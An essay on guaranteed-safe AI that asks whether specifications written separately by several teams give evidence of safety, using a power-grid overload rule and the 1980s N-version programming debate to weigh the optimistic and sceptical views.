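# Independently written specifications as evidence of safety in guaranteed-safe AI

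## Why guaranteed-safe AI depends on who writes the specification

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee about their behaviour. Developers of current AI models rely mostly on testing, in which people probe a system for bad behaviour and fix what they find, but testing can't show that no failures remain. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) and argued that safety-critical AI needs a quantified safety claim that outsiders can inspect, as engineers already provide for aircraft and nuclear plants.

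The proposals share three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* ("specification" for short) is a mathematical statement of which effects or behaviours are acceptable. The *verifier* takes the AI system, the world model and the specification, and produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes. Finding such a proof may take enormous effort, but a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm it, so nobody has to trust the AI system or whatever found the proof.

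Under the 2024 definition, a guaranteed-safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee produced from these parts, which must meet three conditions. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative assurance, such as a proof certificate or a bound on a probability. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it must overstate the range of possible outcomes.

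Formally, a policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed so far. A world model m maps each state of the world and action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the system never breaks some rule. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. This procedure takes ψ as given and does not test whether it is the right function.

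Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a single specification, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them. They allow this because adequate specifications are hard to formulate, and they mention learning from data as one way to obtain several. The formal version, however, has a single specification, ψ. It includes no rule for combining several and does not cover who should write them.

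### What a proof leaves open

According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a proof depends on a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a match between the formal object and the deployed system. For guaranteed-safe AI, most of that list amounts to two worries, that the world model may be wrong and that the specification may differ from what people meant.

Dalrymple and colleagues show, in a simple case, how to quantify uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step and a proof covers n steps, the system will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and n at ten thousand, that is about 99%. They give no similar formula for the chance that the specification is wrong, although the gap between what people specify and what they intend comes first in their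 summary of why advanced AI could be dangerous.

The second doubt is harder to assess because, as Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization*, an article about AI-written software, only the person who wanted a specification can say whether it is correct. Engineers can test a program against its specification, but they can test the specification only against what that person has in mind.

For decades this mattered less, because proofs were so expensive that few projects got far enough to worry about it. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that sells formal verification, distinguishes difficult problems from merely expensive ones and counts verifying a system against a good specification as merely expensive. The essay predicts that if AI makes proofs cheap, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and operating-system kernel and then get stuck, because nobody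 can state precisely what correct behaviour is for most other systems. Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF format, but the resulting specification didn't describe how real PDF readers behave or settle how they should behave.

The first half of that prediction is starting to come true. Lahiri describes two AI tools, VeriStruct, which verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules of data-structure code, and 3DGen, which used the prose standards for 20 network protocol formats to produce provably correct programs for reading them.

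The main public funder of guaranteed-safe AI is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that backs high-risk research. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the budget of its Safeguarded AI programme at £59 million. The original plan of early 2024 included money to train specialised AI models to write world models and proofs, but Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled that part just before applications closed. He explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose models were improving so fast that most of the needed abilities would soon exist anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have picked no team.

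In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann describes the programme's full change of direction. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for training models into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also turned away from its earlier political aim of an international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", because such an agreement had come to look unlikely in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann writes that as proof scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is whatever people must still take on trust after a machine has checked everything it can.

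Ammann wants tools that help people audit specifications by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Her list of methods doesn't include author redundancy, which means having two or more teams separately specify the same safety intent and then comparing the results. Neither her thesis nor the 2024 paper bases any numerical claim on having separate authors. Anyone who hopes that agreement between separate authors could supply the missing confidence has to build the argument from what the 2024 definition permits and from much older work on redundant software.

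### A rule for a power grid

Energy-grid balancing is one of the uses that Ammann names for verified AI, and it makes a convenient test case. Imagine an AI system that dispatches power: every few minutes it decides how much each generator on a grid should produce. Each transmission line has a rating, the load it can carry indefinitely without overheating. When a fault such as a lightning strike knocks out one line, its load shifts at once to the neighbouring lines and may push some of them above their ratings. They can stand that for a while, since metal takes time to heat up and sag. So the operators have a rule: *no line stays overloaded more than fifteen minutes after a fault.* (The fifteen minutes are for illustration.)

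Three teams receive that sentence and the same world model of the grid, and each has to turn the sentence into a formula. They would probably use temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time. One team might write, for every line ℓ:

**always ( overloaded(ℓ) → once≤15 fault )**

Here "always" means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and "once≤15" means "at some moment in the past fifteen minutes". The formula therefore allows line ℓ to carry more than its rating only within fifteen minutes after a fault. A full specification would also set a minimum probability, such as 0.9999, that the formula holds throughout a year. The verifier then has to bound ψ(π, m), the probability that it does hold.

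The grid rule is an easy case. It has clean mathematics, a clear boundary around the system and broad agreement about what the system should do, all of which the Galois essay lists among the features that useful specifications tend to share. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written specifications of limited properties at level 3 on a scale that runs up to 7. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would be far harder to write down. If independently written specifications can't justify confidence in the grid rule, they are unlikely to justify it in the chatbot rule.

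### Four ways to get the formula wrong

An authoring error is any difference between what a specification requires and what its authors should have required, including cases they left out. A shared error is the same authoring error made by two or more teams about the same situation, so that comparing their specifications doesn't reveal it. Comparison catches some kinds of error much better than others.

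**Slips in notation.** Suppose team A drops the subscript and writes "once fault" for "once≤15 fault". The formula now requires only that some fault has occurred in the past. After the grid's first fault, it permits every later overload, and the verifier will still produce a valid proof. Experts do miss slips this small. Lahiri describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it had a one-way arrow where it needed a two-way one. It required everything in the output to appear in both lists but didn't require the program to output anything, so an empty list always passed. An automated check found the gap, along with several more that the human reviewers had missed.

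Comparing the teams' formulas should be good at catching slips. For formulas this simple, a program can search for a history of the grid that one team's formula permits and another's forbids, and it would immediately find an overload an hour after a fault. The comparison would miss a slip only if it occurred in all three formulas.

**Misread intent.** A team can use the notation correctly but understand the rule differently from the operators. Team B takes "fault" to include lines that engineers switch off for maintenance, so a planned disconnection also opens a fifteen-minute window. Such misreadings are easy because ordinary language is ambiguous. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader keeps a single 2 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, while another removes every number that occurs twice and returns 1, 3, 4.

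Comparing the teams' formulas exposes an ambiguous sentence if the teams read it differently, but not if the wording leads them all to the same wrong reading, because their formulas then match. When the formulas differ, somebody still has to ask the operators which reading is right. Asking can help a lot. TiCoder, a tool Lahiri helped to develop, looks for inputs on which several AI-written candidate programs give different results and asks the user which result they wanted. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used the tool.

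**Omitted cases.** The formula above doesn't account for a second fault soon after the first. If one fault occurs at noon and another at 12:14, the second opens a new window, so a line that has been overloaded since noon may stay overloaded until 12:29, nearly twice the operators' limit. A run of faults in a storm could extend the overload much further. Whoever wrote the formula was thinking about one fault at a time. The Galois essay describes the same problem in meetings with clients. When asked whether the specification should allow some behaviour, clients reply that they haven't thought about that situation.

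A comparison can sometimes reveal an omission even when no team has thought of the missing case. Suppose team C wrote the rule forwards, requiring that fifteen minutes after any fault, no line carries more than its rating. That formula forbids the overload at 12:15, which the earlier formula permits, so the search would find the difference even though neither team had considered second faults. This would be luck, because if all three teams had written the rule the way the earlier formula does, their specifications would have agreed and contained the same error.

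**Wrong assumptions from the world model.** The term "overloaded(ℓ)" belongs to the world model, which compares the load on each line with a fixed rating. If someone calculated those ratings for a mild, breezy day, they will be too high for a hot, still afternoon, when the lines cool more slowly. Every formula can then be logically correct and still allow lines to overheat. Comparing the teams' specifications won't reveal the error, because every team writes in the world model's terms and so uses the same ratings. Only a team with a different world model, or someone who checks the ratings directly, could catch it.

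### Separate teams and independent errors

If agreement between independently written specifications justifies any confidence, the natural place to use it is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI from its use in six British industries. The developer writes the case, and an evaluator, such as a regulator, assesses it. In this framework, the argument succeeds if the estimated probability of catastrophe during the deployment is below a threshold, for example 0.1%.

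Their method has six steps. The developer describes the whole system and the decision at hand, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies the assumptions about where the system will run. The developer then divides the system into parts, estimates the risk from each part alone, and then estimates the risk from parts interacting. The result is a tree of claims. The developer may attach a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities into an overall figure.

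In the grid example, one claim in the tree would be that the dispatch system satisfies the formula relative to the world model. The proof supports that claim about as firmly as anything can, but it doesn't support the separate claim that the formula matches what the operators meant. Clymer and colleagues expect the weakest point of a formal argument to be whether its assumptions apply to the real world. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence for such arguments by type, and its criteria for formal verification include sound proofs, traceable assumptions and a match between the verified model and the real system. Agreement between teams fits better under another of the paper's headings, expert judgement, because it is evidence of people's opinions even when the teams write in logic. The quality of that kind of evidence depends on things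 like diversity of expertise and an honest account of uncertainty.

Turning that agreement into a probability requires distinguishing two senses of "independent". *Separation* means that the teams did not communicate or use each other's work, which a project can arrange and document. *Statistical independence* means that one team's error on a situation does not change the probability of another team's error on it. Separating the teams does not guarantee statistical independence.

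Independence is attractive because it makes redundant components less likely to fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) note that if two such components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Their examples are a vehicle's cameras, radar and laser sensors, and a group of AI models that screen for malicious inputs. Neither example involves human authors.

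The same calculation can be applied to the second fault at 12:14. If, for illustration, each of the three teams has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking it and their errors are independent, all three will overlook it one time in a thousand. But teams may overlook it because the operators' sentence, which all three read, says "a fault" in the singular. In that case, if one team misses it, the others are more likely to have missed it too. In the extreme, all three miss it together one time in ten, which is a hundred times as often. The records of who spoke to whom would be identical in both cases.

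## The view that agreement between separate authors justifies confidence

On the most hopeful view of author redundancy, competent teams working separately will rarely make the same mistake, so a specification they agree on is very probably right. The main proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have not argued for this view, but they have provided most of what an argument for it would need.

### What the proponents have written

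Dalrymple and colleagues come closest to this view when they discuss how progress in AI could help with specifications. AI systems could suggest new ones, criticise proposed ones, or "generate examples of cases where two candidate specifications differ". Author redundancy depends on this kind of comparison. They don't say whether the two candidates would come from separate teams or from one team that was undecided between two formulas.

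The same paper argues that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier, because regulators and other outsiders can read and object to them. An outsider who knows enough to object may also know enough to write a second specification, so the second author could be someone with different training and no stake in the product. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if every party can audit the specification, proofs let parties cooperate without much trust. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries ratified partly because each could verify what the others were doing. Companies or governments that distrusted each other could also each write their own specification.

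Extra authors cost money, but the paper also partly addresses this. Once developers have a satisfactory specification, they can verify later AI systems against it much more cheaply, which would spread the cost of writing it over all those systems.

Neither ARIA's original thesis nor the Open Agency Architecture has two teams specify the same intent separately, or treats agreement between them as grounds for confidence. The thesis, which Dalrymple wrote in 2024, requires that "teams of humans" audit the mathematical models, but auditing a model is different from writing a second one. The thesis also included a plan to fund several academic groups with overlapping strengths, to study how stakeholders should deliberate about acceptable risks and bargain over them. The Open Agency Architecture, an earlier form of Dalrymple's plan, would have accepted differing specifications from different stakeholders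 and looked for a fair compromise. Those specifications would differ because the stakeholders want different things, whereas author redundancy needs several specifications of the same thing.

### Writing one rule three times

To try author redundancy on the grid rule, a project would have to work out its own procedure, though it could take several of the steps from recent research on using AI to translate requirements into logic.

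The operators would first give the teams the sentence about fifteen minutes and a written explanation of its purpose, which is to stop lines from overheating. Knowing the purpose may help a team with a case the sentence doesn't settle. The operators would also have to give all the teams the same vocabulary, because a computer can compare two formulas only if terms such as "overloaded(ℓ)" mean the same in both. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, fixed a list of 85 variables before having an AI model translate 64 safety requirements for a kidney dialysis machine into logic, so that the translations would fit together. But no team can write about anything the vocabulary lacks. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a tool for turning sentences into temporal logic, identifies a gap in the available vocabulary as the main obstacle to formalising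 driving laws.

The teams would then draft without contact, and each would freeze its draft by submitting a final version before seeing any other. Otherwise, a team that saw another's formula could adjust its own to match, and the result would look like independent agreement. Research on AI agents that verify programs uses similar precautions. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) contrasts its method with a stripped-down baseline that has "nothing written blind, no freeze and no checks".

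Comparing the drafts as text would not show whether they agree. Two formalisations of a sentence can differ in their names, structure or level of abstraction and still be equivalent, as *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) points out. One team might write "always (overloaded → once≤15 fault)" and another "never (overloaded and not once≤15 fault)", and both permit the same histories of the grid. Formulas can also get the same result from an automatic checker without being equivalent. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which reversing a greater-than sign changes a formula's meaning, but the checker still reports that the formula can be satisfied. Similarly, an AI system could pass all three teams' specifications even if the specifications disagree.

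Hall and Eiers compared formulas using a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver looks for a state that one formula permits and the other forbids. If no such state exists, the formulas are equivalent. If one does, the solver returns it. They had the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 requirements five times, with its randomness turned up, and for 12 requirements the translations were not all equivalent. Two of the requirements, for example, set alarm thresholds for flows of 0 to 200 and of 200 to 400 millilitres a minute, and the translations differed in how they treated a flow of exactly 200.

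The grid rule is about whole histories. Hall and Eiers' method looks at one state at a time, so it can only approximate rules about what happens over time. *NeuroSTAR* compares temporal formulas using automata, simple machines that read a history step by step and accept or reject it. Searching for a history that one team's automaton accepts and another's rejects would check the grid specifications for disagreement, as the solver did for the dialysis machine.

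Someone then has to sort the differences by cause. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) separates ambiguity in the sentence itself from the mistakes that AI translators make, such as misusing the formal language, overreaching, fitting only the common cases and leaving parts out. The distinction is just as useful with human teams, because the remedies differ. Team A can correct a subscript it dropped, but if "fault" has two readings, the operators have to choose one and reword the sentence. Omissions need the most care. The other teams may have avoided one only by luck, so everybody should look for related cases.

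Finally, the teams revise their drafts and compare them again. Showing them concrete cases probably helps. In another of Hall and Eiers' experiments, an AI model answered questions about what the dialysis machine must do and had up to five chances to correct a rejected answer. It reached 80% accuracy when the feedback listed only the requirements it had violated, and 98.5% when the feedback also included a specific counterexample. A grid team would likewise learn more from seeing an overload at 12:29 that its formula permits than from hearing that its formula differs from another.

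Revision removed all 12 disagreements about the dialysis requirements. But the AI model had reworded the ambiguous sentences, so it may have settled on readings that no engineer wanted. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they don't directly measure faithfulness to the original intent. In the grid project, the operators would choose how to read each ambiguous sentence. The project should also keep the frozen drafts, because agreement is weaker evidence once the teams have talked to each other.

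### Three ways to use the results

The project now has three specifications, which may still differ in ways that nobody has noticed. It could prove that the AI system satisfies all of them, go by the majority, or merge them into one.

Sets make the first option easy to analyse. Let A, B and C be the sets of grid histories that each team's formula permits, and let U be the set of unsafe histories, the ones that the operators would want to forbid. An AI system that satisfies all three formulas can produce only histories in A ∩ B ∩ C, the overlap of the three sets. The unsafe histories that remain possible are therefore

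**U ∩ A ∩ B ∩ C,**

the ones that every team permits. A fourth team with permitted set D shrinks this to U ∩ A ∩ B ∩ C ∩ D or leaves it unchanged. Adding a specification can never let in a new unsafe history, however careless the fourth team is and however closely its errors resemble the others'.

Two flawed formulas can even cover each other's gaps. Team A's formula, even with its slip corrected, permits the long overload after a second fault, which team C's forbids. But team C's formula checks the lines only at the fifteen-minute mark, so it permits an overload that begins twenty minutes after a single fault, which team A's forbids. A system proved to satisfy both formulas can allow neither overload, even if nobody noticed the two gaps.

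The argument also works with probabilities, though the guarantee is slightly weaker. If the verifier shows that each of the three formulas holds throughout a year with probability at least 0.9999, the chance that at least one of them fails is at most 0.0003, because at worst the three chances of failure add up.

Majority voting comes from *N-version programming*, in which engineers build several programs from one specification and the system follows the majority of their outputs. A machine that receives three different commands has to follow one of them, so it needs a rule of this kind. A project with several specifications doesn't need to vote, since it can forbid whatever any of them forbids. Voting also gives up the guarantee that adding a specification does no harm. If a project starts with team C's formula and then adds two that overlook second faults, the majority will permit the overload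 until 12:29, which team C's formula forbids.

To merge specifications, the authors discuss their differences and write a single formula. *NeuroSTAR* automates this with several AI generators, using the differences between their candidates to guide them towards one final formula. The researchers first removed 48% of the existing test data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. On the strictest versions of two of the test sets, the tool then reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to support merging too, by showing which constraint a conflict violates instead of which lines of text differ.

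A merged specification is the easiest to audit and needs only one proof. But the people who merge the drafts can make new mistakes, and the result may permit something that every draft forbade. The project could search for histories that the merged specification permits but at least one frozen draft forbids, and require a written reason for each.

### What it costs to satisfy every specification

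Proving against all the specifications gives the strongest protection, but one overcautious team then restricts everyone. Suppose a fourth team forgets the fifteen-minute allowance and forbids overloads altogether. The AI system could comply only by running every line so far below its rating that no likely fault could push a neighbouring line over the limit. The operators would have to leave cheap power stations idle because of a rule they never intended.

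The specifications can also contradict each other. Team A might require the system to disconnect any line still overloaded after fifteen minutes. Team B might forbid disconnecting a line while its neighbours are overloaded, since its load would shift to them. Both are sensible readings of a rule meant to prevent overheating, and they never conflict in good weather. But after a bad enough fault, the system may have to break one of them. If the world model includes such faults and they are likely enough, no system will pass, even though someone or something must still run the grid.

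In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example, the specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority. A project could handle conflicts between the teams' rules by ranking them in the same way. But the system would then break the lower-ranked rule when two rules conflict, so it could produce histories that one of the teams had forbidden, and the set argument would no longer fully hold.

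Three specifications may also need three proofs, and an AI system that meets all of them is harder to find than one that meets any single one. Easy automated proof would help more with the proving than with finding the system. Majority voting doesn't necessarily save work, because the system may satisfy teams A and B in one history and teams B and C in another. The verifier then can't simply prove two of the specifications and ignore the third.

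### The optimistic sum

The numerical case extends to authors what Dalrymple and colleagues wrote about redundant components, whose failure rates multiply if the failures are independent. Take one hazard, such as the second fault at 12:14, and suppose that each team has a 0.01 chance of overlooking it. (The figure is for illustration.) The chance that all three overlook it is

**P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A does) × P(C misses, given that A and B do).**

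If the teams' errors are statistically independent, the second and third factors are also 0.01, and the product is 0.000001, or one in a million.

The advantage is even clearer for a whole specification. Suppose the grid rule has to cover 200 such hazards. A single team would overlook two of them on average, so its specification would probably be wrong somewhere. The chance that all three teams overlook the same hazard is at most 200 in a million, or one in 5,000. To match that alone, a team would have to cut its error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million, which is hard to imagine with any amount of extra care.

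The same assumptions allow a numerical comparison of the combining rules. Suppose each team also has a 0.01 chance of wrongly forbidding a given harmless history, again independently of the others.

| Rule | Chance that a given hazard gets through | Chance of blocking a given harmless history |
|---|---|---|
| One team's specification | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Majority of three | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
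| All three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 100 |

On these figures, a project that cares most about safety should allow an action only if all three specifications permit it, and accept about three times as many false prohibitions as a single team would cause. Majority voting reduces both kinds of error compared with a single team, but lets hazards through about 300 times as often as requiring all three to permit the action.

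Agreement also becomes strong evidence that the drafts are right. All three correctly forbid the hazard about 97% of the time and wrongly permit it one time in a million. So when someone learns only that the drafts agree, the odds are about 970,000 to one that they are right. If a figure like that could go into a safety case, it would largely settle whether the formula matches what the operators meant.

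### Finding errors and gaining confidence

Author redundancy also exposes errors through disagreement. This benefit is separate from the one the optimistic calculation supports, and it needs almost no assumptions. If one formula permits a history that another forbids, and the operators have a definite view about that history, one of the formulas is wrong. This holds however often the teams' errors coincide. With 200 hazards and the error rates above, a project could expect about six disagreements, each of which would reveal a mistake.

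The best evidence for this benefit comes from a test in which Hall and Eiers planted errors in the dialysis requirements. They altered each of the 64 in turn, for instance by changing a threshold, weakening the condition for an alarm or substituting the wrong action. One original requirement required the machine to disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C, and the altered version required the opposite. None of the altered requirements contradicted the other 63, so a check for contradictions would have caught nothing. Comparison with the original requirement caught 63 of the 64 errors and missed one that the fixed list of variables couldn't express. The test was easier than real use, because one of the two versions was always the original, while two real teams may both be wrong. Even so, it shows that a bad requirement can easily go unnoticed until someone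 compares it with another version.

Gaining confidence from agreement is harder because it depends on the second and third factors in the product. If each were 0.5 rather than 0.01, all three teams would overlook the hazard one time in 400 instead of one in a million. The set argument still holds, since adding a third specification can't make matters worse, but it doesn't establish how many unsafe histories remain in the overlap.

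When all five translations of a requirement agree, Hall and Eiers conclude only that the requirement has a single formalisation "under repeated sampling", not that it is the right one. All five come from the same AI model, and Hall and Eiers note that such models tend to resolve an ambiguity in favour of the reading most common in their training data. Five samples could easily agree on a reading that the engineers never intended. Separate human teams have more varied backgrounds, but the one-in-a-million figure requires their errors to be fully independent.

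## The view that redundant authors add little

Sceptics can make two arguments against the optimistic calculation. During a bitter debate over N-version programming in the 1980s, some software engineers concluded that separate authors' errors coincide too often to trust such calculations. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that the facts a specification would need are often missing. If so, a second author won't have them either. Neither group was writing about author redundancy, but both arguments apply to it.

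### A claim without a number

The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and reported in papers of 1985 and 1986 that the programs in their experiment did not. Critics attacked them for this over the next few years. Around 1990, they wrote *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* to answer Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students.

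Knight and Leveson objected partly to wording. Avizienis had called it the "fundamental conjecture" of the method that separate programming efforts would assure a low probability of similar errors in two or more versions. They point out that nobody can test this claim, since almost any number of shared errors is compatible with "low". They instead tested statistical independence, which has an exact definition. The hopeful view of author redundancy has the same weakness. The claim that competent teams will rarely make the same mistake sounds reasonable, but a safety case can't use it until someone replaces "rarely" with a number.

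The assumption of independence also doesn't have to be far wrong to ruin the sums. Knight and Leveson cite a 1985 analysis by Eckhardt and Lee, which showed that even small probabilities of correlated failure take away much of the promised gain. The optimistic calculation for the grid shows why. Keep each team's chance of overlooking a hazard at 0.01, but suppose that a small share u of hazards are traps that every team falls into. On the other hazards, each team errs independently with probability q. The chance that all of n teams overlook a given hazard is then

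**u + (1 − u) × qⁿ.**

If one hazard in a thousand is a trap, u is 0.001, and q must be about 0.009 to keep each team's overall rate at 0.01. For three teams, the second term is less than one in a million, so the total is about one in a thousand, almost all of it from traps. This is a thousand times the optimistic figure. Over 200 hazards, the chance that all three teams overlook the same one rises from one in 5,000 to nearly one in five. The third team hardly lowers the rate, and no number of extra teams can bring it below u. This happens even though the correlation between any two teams' errors is only about 0.1.

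Three teams still do ten times better than one on these figures. A sceptic can accept that but still object to claims of the ten-thousandfold improvement that independence would give.

### What the defenders answered

Avizienis and his former students replied that Knight and Leveson had tested a careless imitation of N-version programming. They said the proper method had rules for isolating the programmers, a strict protocol for communicating with them, and systematic testing. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as Avizienis published it and had enforced isolation just as UCLA did, with some of their programmers 3,000 miles apart. More importantly, nobody had run a controlled comparison to find out whether a stricter process reduces coincident failures. They doubted that testing would reduce them, because people who write tests are likely to make the same common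 errors as people who write programs. On the grid project, for example, an operator who says "a fault" in the singular may well review the formulas one fault at a time.

The defenders also cited a later UCLA study in which two programs rarely had identical faults. Knight and Leveson thought identical faults were the wrong measure, because voting fails when programs go wrong on the same input, even if different faults cause the errors.

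The same can happen with specifications. Suppose faults occur at noon and at 12:14, and a line is overloaded from noon until 12:28 except for one minute at 12:15, so it has almost no time to cool. Team A's corrected formula permits this because the second fault starts a new window. Team C's permits it because it checks the line only at 12:15 and 12:29, when the line is within its rating. The two teams made different mistakes, but a system that satisfies both formulas could still overheat the line. A search for differences between the formulas would find other histories but not this one, since both permit it.

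One of the defenders' arguments works better for specifications than it did for software. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, held that a voting system gives a wrong result only when the errors are similar, because otherwise the versions disagree and the system can detect the error. Knight and Leveson replied that a flight computer that produces no answer has also failed. They wrote that, by Joseph's standard, any program could be made as reliable as you like by having it abort every time. But teams compare specifications before anyone switches the system on, so if they can't agree, the project is delayed by some weeks and no one is endangered.

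Knight and Leveson's remarks on diversity are a bigger problem for author redundancy. To compare the programs' intermediate results, the UCLA researchers had to fix many details in advance, including the algorithms for basic operations. They also proposed banning "underground variables", internal quantities that the common specification didn't mention. Knight and Leveson concluded that the resulting programs were practically identical in design, so it was no surprise that comparing them turned up few identical faults. The grid project faces the same trade-off, since the fixed vocabulary that makes the formulas comparable also steers the teams towards seeing the problem the same way.

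Knight and Leveson never attacked a more modest defence of redundancy. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, which engineers use more heavily when the uncertainty is greater or the consequences of failure are worse. Avizienis, in *Software fault tolerance*, compares it to putting several pilots in a cockpit, or backing up an aircraft's electrical controls with a mechanical linkage. The linkage is the more instructive comparison because it fails for different reasons from the electrical system, whereas three teams reading the same sentence may fail for the same reason.

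Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability, such as the standard for critical aircraft systems of at most one failure in a billion flight hours, but they did not say that engineers should avoid it. They also asked whether the money would do more good if spent on testing or formal verification, a question that only one of the university experiments had investigated. A project with funds for three specification teams should also consider whether to spend the money on testing or formal verification instead.

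### A problem moved into the specification

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a different objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several safety methods. But he says that with the world model, specification and verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing directly about whether it will.

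Nora Ammann answered him and other critics in early 2025, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She claims that one advantage of an explicit specification is that people with different backgrounds can read and audit it. She contrasts this with training an AI model on a written "constitution", where it is unclear how the text affects what the model does. A commenter who works on guaranteed-safe AI added that the proofs confine errors to two gaps, one between the world and its model and the other between the world and the specification.

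This reply supports the case for redundant authors, because a computer can only compare specifications that somebody has written down, but it doesn't show that the comparison is worth the money. Ammann herself says that auditing is not enough to close the gap between a specification and what people meant. Separate teams could equally do Hatfield-Dodds's threat modelling. Comparing three lists of threats would cost far less than comparing three formal specifications, and might catch many of the same omissions.

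Ammann also points out that most other approaches to AI safety have trouble capturing what people intend. That is a fair defence of guaranteed-safe AI against those approaches, but it is not a reason to hire a second team to write the specification.

### Facts that nobody has

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal proofs work on systems of symbols whose rules somebody has fully written out, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no such complete rules. His example of what verification can do is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the software contained no internal bugs of certain kinds, but not that the landing would succeed.

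Hatfield-Dodds gives an example from biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed provably safe machines for synthesising DNA, and he took this to mean that the machine must prove each sequence harmless to people. He thinks that would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says researchers had only recently noticed that some RNA in the human gut assembles itself into rectangles, and nobody really knew what it was doing there.

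If three teams of biologists had each specified "harmless DNA" the year before that discovery, none could have written a clause about this RNA, and their specifications would have agreed in omitting it. In the formula above, hazards that nobody knows about belong to u, the share that every team misses, which adding teams doesn't reduce. This makes ignorance a worse problem for author redundancy than the coincident errors that worried Knight and Leveson, because clearer wording might stop three teams from misreading a sentence in the same way, but it can't supply a fact that none of them has.

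Ammann answers that a world model can be useful without being exact, provided it errs on the safe side. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. She suggests ruling out dangerous viruses by checking every protein in a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This wouldn't require simulating a whole human body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. In the comments below her post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such cautious models are feasible without being too broad to be useful, and asked for a working demonstration.

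Omohundro, replying to the talk, said that he and Tegmark never meant for machines to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. A specification that lists what is permitted keeps unknown hazards out, whereas one that lists what is forbidden lets them through. But a single team writing alone gets this protection too, because it comes from forbidding everything by default. Extra authors would help only if the board had approved something dangerous and they knew something the board didn't.

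Another defence is that a specification may itself allow a small probability of harm. Martinez Suñe made this point after Dickson accused the proponents of promising failure rates of zero. Dalrymple had already conceded in *A list of core AI safety problems* that nobody will have enough information to prove that no catastrophe can happen, and wrote that the aim is a guaranteed bound on its probability. Dickson answered that against the worst threats only near-certainty is useful, because a one-in-a-hundred chance that a machine makes a bioweapon is still too high. Whoever is right, this defence doesn't help the case for redundant authors, because a proof that the grid formula holds with probability 0.9999 doesn't account for the chance that the formula should have mentioned second faults.

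### Harms that nobody listed

A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* distinguished two tasks that people tend to conflate when they talk about "safety". The first, proving that a program does what its author wants, is hard but manageable. The second, proving that it harms nothing elsewhere, is harder. The commenter imagined a program whose ordinary, innocent-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To rule this out, whoever writes the specification would have to know in advance all the ways actions can harm the rest of the world.

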